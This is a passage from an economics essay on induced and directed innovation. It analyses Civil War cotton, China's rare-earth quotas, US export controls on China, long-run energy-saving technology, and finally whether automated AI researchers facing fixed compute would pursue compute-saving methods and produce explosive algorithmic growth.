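The recovery also began before most of the new gins had appeared. Hanlon replies that many carding and opening improvements already existed by then, and that merchants could store cotton for up to a year in the expectation of better machines. He takes more seriously the possibility that machine makers learned by doing once mills had switched to Indian cotton. In that case the improvements came from practice, without anyone needing to judge which research would be most profitable. The patents are good evidence that invention changed direction, whichever explanation is right. The evidence for strong bias is weaker, since it comes from one episode and a handful of price series.

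These improvements did not restore output during the war. Cutting waste from 22 per cent to between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent yields only 5 to 8 per cent more yarn from each bale of Indian cotton. Better machines also let mills use cotton they would otherwise have avoided, but British cotton consumption remained low until 1865. Production recovered almost as soon as the war ended.

### China's rare-earth quotas

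Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts, lighting and electronics. They are hard to replace. For example, an electric car's motor can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead of rare-earth ones, but the motor would be about 30 per cent heavier.

China mined 98 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent, and in September it reportedly halted shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the element. New mines elsewhere took years to open and produced less than planned. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

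In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) studied the industries that use rare earths. They measured each industry's exposure by how much of each element it needed, directly or through its suppliers, and how hard that element was to replace. They used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them. One came from the Korean company Daesung Electric, which designed a position sensor without a rare-earth magnet and gave the recent price rise as its reason.

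Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had about 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010 than it would otherwise have had. In China, where manufacturers still had plenty of rare earths, there was no clear effect. The estimate adjusts for each industry's total patents, so it measures the direction of invention rather than the amount. Patenting for rare-earth technologies fell back after 2015, which makes a general boom in electric cars and wind turbines a less likely explanation, because such a boom should have kept patenting rising.

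More surprisingly, exports from the exposed industries outside China also grew faster than those from other industries in the same countries, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure. Alfaro and colleagues argue that redirected invention can more than cancel the higher cost of a scarce input in industries that depend on it heavily. But the comparison runs to 2018, so it includes three years when rare earths were cheap again. It also shows only that exposed industries grew faster than others, which could happen even if the shortage had made all of them poorer.

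To estimate the overall effect, Alfaro and colleagues modeled world trade and treated the restrictions as an export tax that tripled the foreign price.

| Loss of consumption | Technology fixed | Technology adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.076% | 0.021% |
| United States | 0.039% | 0.009% |
| Japan | 0.047% | 0.012% |

In the model, invention removes about three-quarters of the loss, but the loss is very small to begin with because rare earths make up a tiny part of any economy's costs. The model is not an independent test of induced innovation, because Alfaro and colleagues inferred σ between rare earths and labour from how patenting had responded to prices, which assumes that the theory is correct. They then chose another parameter to reproduce the observed rise in patents. Their values of σ range from 0.77 in transport equipment to 1.39 in textiles, and tend to be lowest in the industries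 that use rare earths most heavily.

The inventions did not end the world's dependence on China. According to the American think tank IFP (2025), by October 2025 China had imposed new controls on rare-earth exports to every country, with potentially extraordinary effects. The dependence probably persisted partly because companies had less incentive to save rare earths once the quotas ended and prices fell. A company then had little to gain from further work on a heavier motor that used none.

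### The 2007 export rule

In June 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a product was for military use. Many avoided the risk by not selling at all. The draft rule covered 77 product groups, but the government dropped 18 after public comments and a review, leaving 59.

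*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled product groups before 2007 with firms that had imported only the 18 dropped ones. The dropped products are a better comparison than ordinary imports because American officials had once considered them sensitive enough to control. The comparison is still imperfect, because officials dropped them partly for being less useful to the military.

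The affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to those of the comparison firms. Their imports of the same products from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss.

| Change relative to comparison firms | |
|---|---|
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
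| Patents related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Other patents | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |

Related patents rose by the larger percentage, but they had been rare, and most of the additional patents were in other fields. The increase in other fields suggests that the firms were not only trying to replace their lost imports, because then other patents should have stayed level or fallen as inventors switched to related work. Some of that increase may have come from firms adapting in other ways, such as redesigning products so that they no longer needed the missing part, but it is impossible to tell from the patents how much.

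Domestic suppliers responded more narrowly. Chinese manufacturers of the controlled products applied for 361 per cent more related patents, while their other patents and their research spending did not rise significantly. The percentage is so large because suppliers had filed few related patents before. Their chance of filing at least one in a given year rose by 4.4 percentage points, from about 2 per cent. For these firms the rule worked more like protection from American competitors than like scarcity, and it gave them a larger market at home. Liu and colleagues cite a historical parallel from Réka Juhász, who found that the blockade of France during the Napoleonic Wars encouraged French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning.

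The effect on suppliers may be exaggerated. Liu and colleagues had to identify suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule, and some firms may have become suppliers because they had already developed the products.

The main result is better supported, but parts of it are still uncertain. Patents granted by the Chinese office rose along with applications, so the increase is less likely to come only from firms copying foreign technology. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm to a very similar one, the rise in patenting remained clear but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Despite the extra invention, the affected firms' sales ended up 3.4 per cent lower than those of the comparison firms, and their capital 5.7 per cent lower.

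### Firms on the Entity List

A World Bank study, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), reached almost the opposite conclusion about a different American restriction, the Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that can receive certain American goods and technology only under licence. It included 3 Chinese firms in 1997 and 345 in 2022. The study compared Chinese firms on the list with similar firms in the same sector that were not on it. After a firm was added, its patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent. When patents were weighted by later citations, the fall was 14 per cent, which suggests that quality declined too.

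| | 2007 rule | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Particular products | Particular firms |
| Start of restriction | 2007 | 2013 to 2019, depending on the firm |
| Comparison group | Importers of the 18 dropped product groups | Similar unlisted firms |
| Patents counted | Inventions and utility models filed in China | Inventions only, wherever first filed |
| Firms that rarely patent | Included | Excluded |
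| Change in patent applications | +41.3% | −9.9% |

Part of the difference arises because importers affected by the 2007 rule lost some equipment and components but could keep working with American researchers, while listed firms could lose those relationships as well. Cao and colleagues found that listed firms put fewer American inventors on their later patents, and that the whole decline in patenting came from firms that had worked with Americans before. Listed firms without such partners filed more patents, if anything.

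Collaborators are an input to research itself, so a laboratory that loses its most knowledgeable partners has a stronger reason to invent but less ability to do so. A mill without American cotton, by contrast, can still design a better gin. The American controls on AI chips since 2022 also restrict an input to research.

Listed firms may lose customers too. Huawei, which joined the list in 2019, lost Google's services for its smartphones and developed its own operating system as a substitute. It also lost access to the newest chips, and its market share shrank. A firm that expects fewer foreign sales has less to gain from new products and less reason to patent them abroad, and listed firms' international patent applications fell.

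*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, a study of manufacturers on China's stock exchanges, found that Entity List controls raised research intensity by about 17 per cent in the following year, partly through subsidies and more strongly in state-owned firms. Research intensity usually means research spending relative to sales, so it can rise when sales fall. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) compared firms on the Entity List with similar firms not on it from 2015 to 2022, and found no increase in either research spending or intensity. If subsidies explain some of the increase in the first study, that part was a reaction to a political decision and not directly to scarcity. Subsidies explain the response to the 2007 rule less well, because private firms drove the increase in patenting that followed it.

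The choice of patents probably explains some of the gap as well. Liu and colleagues counted both invention patents and utility models, which protect smaller improvements. But the rise they found in granted patents is for invention patents alone, so utility models cannot explain the whole increase. Cao and colleagues left out firms with fewer than three years of patenting between 2006 and 2021, so they could have missed many firms that began to invent only after losing a supplier. Their citation-based measure of quality could also fall if foreign inventors paid less attention to a listed firm's work, even if the work was as good as before.

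The two studies' results are more similar for firms that were not targets. Cao and colleagues used citations to trace which fields of technology build on which others. Chinese firms patented slightly more in fields that the sanctioned fields build on, much as domestic suppliers did after 2007. Chinese firms patented less in fields that build on the sanctioned ones.

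## Energy over the short and long run: is a bottleneck removed or only eroded?

Economists have used American data on energy use and prices, which go back to 1949, to study whether energy-saving technology removes the bottleneck created by scarce energy or only eases it. Removing a bottleneck could mean any of three things.

Removing an energy bottleneck could mean raising the ceiling on output. If capital and labour are plentiful and each unit of output needs a fixed amount of energy, an invention that halves this amount doubles what the economy can produce from the same energy supply, but output then stops at the new ceiling. Removing the bottleneck could also mean sustained growth. If inventions raise output per unit of energy by 2 per cent every year, output can grow at that rate indefinitely on a constant energy supply. Or it could mean that energy's share of costs stays stable or falls.

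An economy can keep growing without energy's share of costs being stable. In the example of 2 per cent growth, extra capital or labour would add nothing to output, so energy would take all the income. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) describes the opposite case, a Cobb–Douglas economy with a finite stock of oil and no technical progress. Oil's share of costs never changes, but output shrinks as the oil runs down. With an oil share of 5 per cent and the paper's other parameter values, output shrinks by about 0.1 per cent a year.

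### The long-run elasticity in Acemoglu's model

Acemoglu's price formula can be used to work out what happens to cost shares once technology has adjusted. In the version with state dependence, the relative price of H changes with H/L raised to the power (σ − 2 + δ)/(1 − δσ). Inverting this exponent and changing its sign gives the long-run elasticity of substitution:

$$\sigma_{LR} = \frac{1-\delta\sigma}{2-\delta-\sigma}$$

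This is only arithmetic on the published formula, and it holds only under the stability condition that σ is below 1/δ, which complements always meet. Subtracting the result from 1 gives

$$1-\sigma_{LR} = \frac{(1-\delta)(1-\sigma)}{2-\delta-\sigma}$$

which is positive whenever σ and δ are both below 1. Complements therefore stay complements in the long run unless δ is exactly 1. In that case the long-run elasticity is 1, however small σ is.

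| σ with fixed technology | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1 |

Even a δ slightly below 1 matters when one input grows enormously. Suppose σ is 0.5, each input starts with half of total costs, and the abundant input grows a thousandfold. The scarce input's share rises to 99.9 per cent if technology is fixed, 97 per cent if δ is 0, and 65 per cent if δ is 0.9. It stays at 50 per cent only if δ is 1. The formula does not determine how fast output grows or how long the adjustment takes.

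### American energy-saving technology since 1949

*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) is the most influential attempt to measure this process for energy. It treats capital and labour as one combined input and finds that American firms can barely substitute between that input and fossil fuel in the short run.

An early version, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012), explains the method. Hassler and colleagues assumed that technology improves fairly smoothly, rather than looking for price changes unrelated to technology. They then searched for the σ that made the implied technology series smoothest and found 0.004, with a standard error of 0.013. The series jumped around unless σ was below about 0.05. A σ of 0.8 would imply that energy-saving technology improved more than 500-fold between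 1980 and 1998.

With σ set at 0.02, the growth of energy-saving technology followed fuel prices.

| Period | Fossil fuel prices | Growth of energy-saving technology per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–1973 | Falling | 0.15% |
| 1973–1981 | Rising steeply | 3.69% |
| 1982–1998 | Falling | 1.80% |
| Late 1990s to 2009 | Rising | 2.35% |

Hicks would have predicted the acceleration after 1973. But when prices fell after 1981, progress remained much faster than before the oil shocks, so something other than the current direction of prices must have helped sustain it. With a σ near zero, slow switching to existing equipment also counts as new technology, as it does in Känzig and Williamson's series.

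Hassler and colleagues also found that, after smoothing out short-term fluctuations, each extra percentage point of growth in the technology of capital and labour went with 1.23 points less growth in energy-saving technology. They interpret this trade-off as research effort moving from one to the other, and note that the productivity slowdown of the 1970s coincided with faster energy saving. However, sixty years of smoothed data contain only a few such swings, and anything else that slowed productivity in the 1970s would also have contributed to the pattern.

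### How large will energy's share become?

To project the future, Hassler and colleagues built a model with a fixed number of researchers, who work either on saving energy or on making capital and labour more productive. The percentage improvement in each technology depends only on how many researchers work on it that year. This trade-off is Kennedy's frontier in a modern growth model, and it corresponds to Acemoglu's special case in which δ is 1.

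As in Kennedy's model, the slope of the frontier determines the long-run cost shares. If gaining 1 percentage point of growth in the other technology means giving up T points of growth in energy saving, energy's share settles at

$$S_E = \frac{1}{1+T}$$

T was 1.23 in the 2012 regression, which gives a share of about 45 per cent. Hassler and colleagues described this as close to one half, about ten times the post-war level, and it came with slow consumption growth. Adding a second source of energy, such as coal or a renewable, reduced the projected share to just under 30 per cent and raised growth to almost 2 per cent a year.

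Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's later projections were much more optimistic. In *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (2019), energy's share rises to just under 10 per cent. Without research directed at saving energy, it would rise to 100 per cent, because the dwindling supply of fuel would eventually leave some capital idle. The version published in 2021 concludes that consumption can keep growing with a modest energy share even if energy prices rise forever.

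*Finite Resources and the World Economy* reprints the parameters behind the published projections. The table compares the implications of these parameters with those of the 2012 estimates when oil is the only source of energy.

| | 2012 estimates | 2021 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving growth given up for 1 point of other progress (T) | 1.2 points | about 13 points |
| Energy's long-run cost share | 45% | 7% |
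| Growth of output per year | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Growth of energy-saving technology per year | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Change in energy use per year | −0.9% | −1.5% |

The theory is much the same in both columns. The main difference is T, which is about ten times higher in the later column because the later estimates imply that saving energy requires giving up much less other progress. Whether energy eventually takes 7 per cent of income or nearly half depends on T, which nobody observes directly.

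If the 2021 estimates are right, invention removes the bottleneck in all three senses. Output grows for ever even though the supply of oil shrinks every year, and energy's share stays small. But energy-saving technology would have to improve about 29-fold over a century, which is faster than the 2.4 per cent a year it averaged from 1973 to 2009. The model also assumes that the same number of researchers can achieve the same percentage improvement every year, however much progress has already been made. Popp's citation data suggest otherwise for energy research, since newer patents in most fields were less useful to later inventors than older ones.

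### How much energy saving came from high prices?

Känzig and Williamson used their own quarterly series to study what had driven energy-saving technology. They put the series in a statistical model with output, energy use, energy prices, general prices and the technology of capital and labour. They then separated three kinds of surprise, or "shocks": changes in energy prices, advances in the technology of capital and labour, and energy-saving advances unrelated to energy prices.

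A typical price shock raised energy prices by nearly 10 per cent. Output and energy use began to fall after about a year, and energy-saving technology improved after a delay. After eight years, price shocks accounted for about a third of the unpredicted variation in energy-saving technology. Energy-saving advances unrelated to prices accounted for most of the rest.

Price shocks also slowed improvements in the technology of capital and labour, and explained over 15 per cent of the unpredicted variation in that technology over periods of up to ten years. This is called crowding out: invention aimed at one input comes at the expense of invention aimed at others. It helps explain why output stayed low for so long after a price shock.

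Känzig and Williamson agree with Hassler and colleagues that σ is close to zero in the short run and that energy saving accelerated after the oil shocks, but they disagree about the main cause. Hassler and colleagues emphasise prices, whereas Känzig and Williamson find that prices were crucial in the 1970s but that other advances mattered more in the 1990s and early 2000s. The American government was then promoting efficiency through programmes such as Energy Star, which began in 1992. Känzig and Williamson also note that output has grown much faster than energy use since the 1970s. Price shocks cannot easily explain this, because they reduce both, while an energy-saving advance not prompted by prices raises output and reduces energy use.

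The estimate of one third may understate the influence of prices because it covers only departures from the model's forecast. If inventors worked steadily on saving energy because they expected it to stay expensive, the forecast would already include much of their progress. The advances "unrelated to prices" are what remains after the other two kinds of shock are removed. Känzig and Williamson support their interpretation with evidence that an unexpected rise in the share of energy-saving patents had almost the same effects as one of these advances. But regulation and subsidies can also increase patenting, so these advances need not be lucky discoveries.

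The two studies also differ on crowding out. Känzig and Williamson found only a weak correlation between the growth rates of the two technologies, and an advance in one had little lasting effect on the other. That makes the strong trade-off in the 2012 regression look less general, although the regression used smoothed trends and so measured slower changes. If crowding out occurs mainly after price shocks, the recessions that follow may be partly responsible, since firms with falling sales have less money for research of any kind.

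### Energy taxes and slow adjustment

Even if the long-run elasticity is 1, energy can limit output for a long time before technology adjusts. Casey (2018), in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, shows how much this delay matters by comparing two models of the American economy. In the first, a Cobb–Douglas model, firms can substitute away from energy immediately. In the second, existing machines need fixed amounts of energy, and firms can reduce these amounts only through research on new machines. Both models have a long-run elasticity of 1 and, without new policies, make the same long-run predictions.

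Casey chose a path of energy taxes that would cut energy use by 40 per cent between 2005 and 2055 in the Cobb–Douglas model. In the model with research, the same taxes missed the target by 15 percentage points and cost consumers twice as much. Cumulative energy use over the next century was also 24 per cent higher than in the Cobb–Douglas model, which matters for the climate because carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. A government that relied on the Cobb–Douglas model would therefore overestimate how much a given tax would reduce energy use.

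Casey also simulated a one-off improvement in energy efficiency. It reduced energy use at first but made further research on efficiency less worthwhile, so energy use later rose above what it would otherwise have been. In the 2018 draft, the two effects eventually cancelled out. In the version published in 2024, the improvement raises long-run energy use. Inventors do less to save energy, which adds to the usual rebound effect of people using more of it. According to Casey, a permanent research subsidy avoids this problem because its effect on the incentive lasts.

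Unlike Hassler and colleagues, Casey assumes that energy never runs out but becomes steadily more expensive to extract, and argues that this fits the data better because total energy use has kept rising. Without new policies, energy use in Casey's model continues to grow, so efficiency does not have to make up for a shrinking supply.

### Jones's hypothesis

In 2005, the economist Charles Jones proposed an explanation for why the long-run elasticity would be 1 even though firms can barely substitute in the short run. Each production method allows little substitution, but people keep discovering new methods, and a firm can choose among all the known ones. Jones showed that, under certain assumptions, the full set of methods behaves like a Cobb–Douglas production function.

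Let X be capital and labour combined, and let E be energy. A method produces a units of output per unit of X and b units per unit of E, and it needs both in fixed proportions. Suppose the number of known methods that are at least this good in both respects is $N a^{-p} b^{-q}$, where N grows with discoveries, and p and q measure how rare very efficient methods are. The best methods lie roughly where this number falls to one:

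$$a^{p}\, b^{q} = N$$

A firm that wastes neither input picks a method for which aX = bE = Y. Replacing a with Y/X and b with Y/E gives

$$Y = \left(N X^{p} E^{q}\right)^{1/(p+q)}$$

This is a Cobb–Douglas function in which energy's cost share is always q/(p + q). With energy fixed, output keeps rising as X grows, because there is always a method that uses more X and less energy.

The result depends on two assumptions about the methods that can be discovered. First, at any level of energy efficiency, the same fraction of the methods above that level must exceed it by more than 10 per cent. Second, a method's energy efficiency must be unrelated to how well it uses capital and labour. If the fraction in the first assumption falls as efficiency rises, substitution away from energy gets harder and the long-run elasticity falls below 1.

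American data fit the hypothesis but are a weak test of it. Fossil fuel accounted for about 3 per cent of income in 1949. Its share rose sharply in the 1970s, fell from 1981 until the late 1990s and then rose again. Hassler and colleagues saw no clear long-run trend, and concluded in 2012 that they could not rule out an elasticity of 1 over very long periods. But the share took only about 25 years to rise and fall back, and fuel prices also fell during the second half of that time, so its return to a low level is weak evidence that new methods had replaced energy.

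Longer records give less support to the idea that energy's share of costs stays constant. In Sweden, that share was far larger in the early nineteenth century than it is today. It would not have changed in a Cobb–Douglas economy. One would expect it to fall if energy and other inputs are complements and useful energy has become more plentiful.

Evidence on capital and labour also counts against Jones. Raval's low estimates for American factories came from differences in local wages that tend to last for decades. The factories had plenty of time to choose suitable methods, yet the two inputs remained complements. This evidence is not decisive. Machine makers sell to the whole country and may not design equipment for one area's wages, so the comparison measures the choice among existing methods better than it measures invention.

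### Physical limits

Jones's assumption cannot hold without limit for a process that has a maximum efficiency. If no method can produce more than $\bar b$ units of output per unit of energy, output can never exceed $\bar b E$, so energy again sets a fixed ceiling.

Some of these limits are exact. A heat engine can turn at most a fraction $1 - T_c/T_h$ of its heat into work, where $T_h$ is the temperature of the heat source and $T_c$ that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 600°C and surroundings at 25°C, the limit is 66 per cent. A power station that achieves 45 per cent could raise its efficiency by less than half, and at 1 per cent a year it would reach the limit in under 40 years. Hotter steam raises the limit, but never to 100 per cent. Large electric motors turn more than 90 per cent of their electricity into motion, so they have even less room to improve.

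Ayres and van den Bergh (2013), in *The underestimated contribution of energy to economic growth*, argue that physical constraints limit how far energy, capital and labour can substitute for one another. They also argue that energy matters much more for growth than its small cost share suggests, and that nobody can safely assume growth will follow its historical trend.

However, an economy can still get more value from each unit of energy after its engines reach their efficiency limit. A lighter car needs less work from its engine, and a well-insulated house needs less heat from its boiler. People can also spend more of their income on things that use little energy. The energy-saving term in Hassler and colleagues' model includes all these changes, so a 29-fold improvement would not require engines to become 29 times as efficient. Nobody knows where the limit for a whole economy lies, but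 growth can continue on a fixed supply of energy only if there is no limit or it is too distant to matter.

An economy can also replace the scarce source of energy. In *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, Hassler and colleagues add a renewable source that can replace oil. Oil use eventually falls towards zero while output keeps growing, and energy's share of income stays small. But renewable energy needs land or some other fixed resource, so each extra unit costs more than the last. With their parameter values, energy supply eventually grows at only half the rate of output, so energy-saving technology has to keep improving indefinitely to make up the difference.

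## Whether the models predict compute-saving by automated researchers

If an AI developer's supply of cognitive labour grew a thousandfold while its stock of chips for experiments stayed the same, research compute would be the scarce input, as fuel was in the energy models. Hicks and Acemoglu would both expect the automated researchers to look for methods that save compute. Whether those methods could keep research accelerating depends on how fast such ideas run out, which neither theory determines.

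### The compute bottleneck argument

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that fixed compute would soon stop the feedback loop between better algorithms and more automated researchers. Epoch AI's earlier work judged a self-sustaining loop about as likely as not if researchers' effort is the only input. But researchers also learn from experiments, which require compute. If thinking is a poor substitute for experimental results, each extra researcher adds less as researchers per experiment increase.

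Better planning would ease the difficulty only temporarily. Researchers could get more from each experiment until their methods were as good as possible. After that, a fixed amount of compute would yield a fixed flow of results, which would produce less and less progress because new ideas get harder to find.

Epoch AI supports the argument with three observations, none of which is strong evidence. First, of the software fields Epoch AI examined, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year, but two things can grow at the same rate without being complements. Second, better programming tools have already automated much of the coding in research without causing an explosion, but they automated only part of a researcher's work. Third, σ between capital and labour in American manufacturing is about 0.7, but a factory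 is not much like an AI company. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research and that it could be 1 or higher.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, translated the argument into numbers so that he could criticise it. In the CES function, let α be the weight on compute and hold compute at 1. As cognitive labour grows without limit, the speed of research approaches

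$$\alpha^{1/\rho}$$

With equal weights and ρ = −0.4 (σ of about 0.71), this is 2^2.5, or nearly 6. With ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), it is 2^5, or 32. The table gives the speed of research relative to its starting speed.

| Growth in cognitive labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

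A ceiling on speed does not limit how far research can eventually go. At 5.7 times the normal speed, ten years of progress would take about 21 months. Epoch AI makes the stronger claim that a σ of 0.7 would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not tell how Epoch AI had reached the tenfold figure, and the ceiling alone does not imply it.

The assumption of equal weights matters as much as the value of ρ. The weight on compute is its initial share of research costs. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 56 if compute starts at 20 per cent of costs and 1.7 if it starts at 80 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the division of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers among the biggest unknowns.

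### Which methods researchers would look for

Better research methods could raise these ceilings. In the CES function, let $A_K$ be the technology term for research compute, $K$, and $A_L$ the term for cognitive labour, $L$. When $A_K$ rises, researchers learn more from each hour of chip time, for example because they can recognise a failing experiment early and stop it. When $A_L$ rises, each automated researcher gets more done, for example through a better way of searching old results.

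In Acemoglu's model, researchers would concentrate on augmenting compute if compute and cognitive labour are complements, and on augmenting cognitive labour if they are substitutes. Relative demand for compute falls in both cases, so the prediction that abundant researchers save compute does not depend on σ. But σ does affect how they would save it. With complements, one would expect experiments to use less compute and be more informative, and with substitutes, researchers to get better at working things out without experiments.

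Acemoglu's long-run formula also gives the size of the shift. If σ is 0.71 and cognitive labour grows a thousandfold relative to compute, compute-augmenting technology improves relative to labour-augmenting technology. The improvement is about 7-fold when δ, the degree of state dependence, is 0, 21-fold when δ is 0.5, and 1,000-fold when δ is 1. The ceiling on research speed is proportional to $A_K$, so a 7-fold improvement with no change in $A_L$ would raise it from nearly 6 to about 40. But the formula gives only the ratio of the two technologies, and it doesn't include the time the shift takes.

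Abundant researchers and scarce chips can have opposite effects on the amount of invention. With a CES function, more cognitive labour always makes a compute-augmenting method more valuable. Fewer chips make it less valuable if compute's share of costs is above 1 − σ (29 per cent when σ is 0.71), because the developer has fewer chips to use it on. A developer that loses chips to export controls may therefore have less reason to invent such methods, even though gaining a million automated researchers would give it more.

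### How a developer differs from Acemoglu's economy

Inventors in Acemoglu's model sell their machines and use prices to decide which input to serve. Researchers inside an AI company usually sell nothing to one another, so a shadow price replaces the market price. An input's shadow price is the extra research output the company would get from one more unit of it. A new method is worth more to the company when the input it augments has a high shadow price and when the company uses a lot of that input. The price and market-size effects therefore both still apply, provided that managers act on the shadow price. A team that has to give back whatever compute it saves has little reason to save any, like the builders who chose the insulation but did not pay the energy bill.

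In Acemoglu's version with state dependence, a fixed number of scientists invent the machines that a separate group of skilled and unskilled workers use. Automated researchers would do both jobs, running experiments and inventing better ways to run them. Adding more of them would therefore increase both the supply of inventors and the incentive to save compute. The model leaves out the increase in inventors, so in this respect it probably understates the amount of compute-saving invention.

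Automated researchers also run on chips, so a developer can turn one input into the other. If it has more researchers than it can use, it should move chips from running researchers to running experiments. But a developer that already uses half of its chips for experiments can at most double its experiment compute this way.

The most serious difference is that scientists in Acemoglu's model need only their own time, whereas finding a compute-saving method may itself take compute. For example, researchers have to let many experiments finish to learn which ones they can safely stop early. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that some innovations take a great deal of computation to develop, while others take little in total but need a lot of hardware at once. A team from the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed the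 literature, ran small tests, and found that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

That finding is about better algorithms for AI models in general, and methods for running experiments with less compute may be easier to test. The advances also come from years when compute kept growing, so researchers had less reason to look for ideas they could test with little compute. Even so, if compute-saving methods take many experiments to develop, a shortage of compute also slows the search for them.

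### Two conditions for explosive growth

Whitfill and Wu provide an equation for the whole feedback loop:

$$\dot A = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}, \qquad L = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

A is the quality of a developer's algorithms, $\dot A$ is its rate of improvement, and θ is a constant. F is the CES function of research compute and cognitive labour, which consists of H human researchers plus the automated ones. $K_{\text{inf}}$ is the compute available for running automated researchers, each of which needs c units at first and fewer as A rises. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is below 1, a constant research effort produces ever slower percentage growth.

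Growth is explosive if the growth rate of A rises without limit. When compute and cognitive labour are complements, F cannot exceed a fixed multiple of K, however many researchers there are. The growth rate $\dot A/A$ then depends on A only through $A^{\phi-1}$, which rises with A only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, since it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could produce explosive growth without AI.

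In this version, better algorithms leave research compute unchanged. Davidson objects that the input researchers need is experiments, and that they need compute only to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

To put this into the equation, replace K with AK. Once A is large, the human researchers hardly matter, and effective compute and cognitive labour both grow in proportion to A. F has constant returns to scale, so it grows in proportion to A too:

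$$\dot A \approx \text{constant} \times A^{\phi+\lambda}$$

Growth is then explosive if φ + λ is above 1, whatever the value of σ. This extends the published model, in which Whitfill and Wu derive that condition only for substitutes. The extension assumes that every gain in efficiency increases effective research compute by the same proportion.

If efficiency gains stretch research compute by $A^m$, the two cases above correspond to m = 0 and m = 1, and the true value may lie in between. When the inputs are complements, the one that grows more slowly eventually determines the speed of research, so the condition becomes φ + mλ > 1. The table uses φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, and assumes that compute is already the bottleneck when algorithms improve 100-fold.

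| m | Effective research compute | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 0.10 |
| 0.5 | × 10 | × 0.40 |
| 1 | × 100 | × 1.6 |

Only the last row shows acceleration, and a mild one.

Rearranging φ + λ > 1 gives λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This ratio, known as the returns to software research, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The published central estimates that Tadepalli lists include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. For complements, growth is explosive only if m, which measures how far efficiency gains stretch research compute, is above 1 divided by this ratio. The threshold for m is 0.83 if the returns are 1.2, and 0.53 if they are 1.89. If the returns are 0.83, even m = 1 is too low.

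The margins of error around most of these estimates include values below 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the returns at about 1, the threshold. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also from Forethought, Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about the returns, but they name two major obstacles: fixed compute for experiments and the months it could take to train each new generation of AI.

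Neither version of the equation lets researchers choose what to work on. Suppose they could work only on raising $A_K$. As long as cognitive labour stayed abundant, research output would be proportional to $A_K K$, and $A_K$ would follow the same kind of equation as A, with its own value of φ. Explosive growth would then require that φ for compute-saving research, plus λ, exceed 1. It would no longer be ruled out when compute and cognitive labour are complements. Whether it happened would depend on how quickly compute-saving ideas get harder to find, which no published estimate measures separately.

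### Reorganising research and finding other routes

Davidson also argues that σ might be higher in AI research than in manufacturing. He cites Jones's hypothesis that new production methods bring the elasticity close to 1 in the long run, and suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of years. They could plan a reorganisation that quickly, but Jones's mechanism relies on discovering better methods. If researchers have to test a new method on training runs that last for weeks, faster thinking doesn't shorten the runs.

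He also argues that estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. That is slightly above the ceiling implied by ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, so either the guess or the ceiling is wrong. In the CES function, however, better researchers are represented by a higher $A_L$, which cannot raise the ceiling. They can exceed the ceiling only if they also learn more from each experiment, which would augment compute as well.

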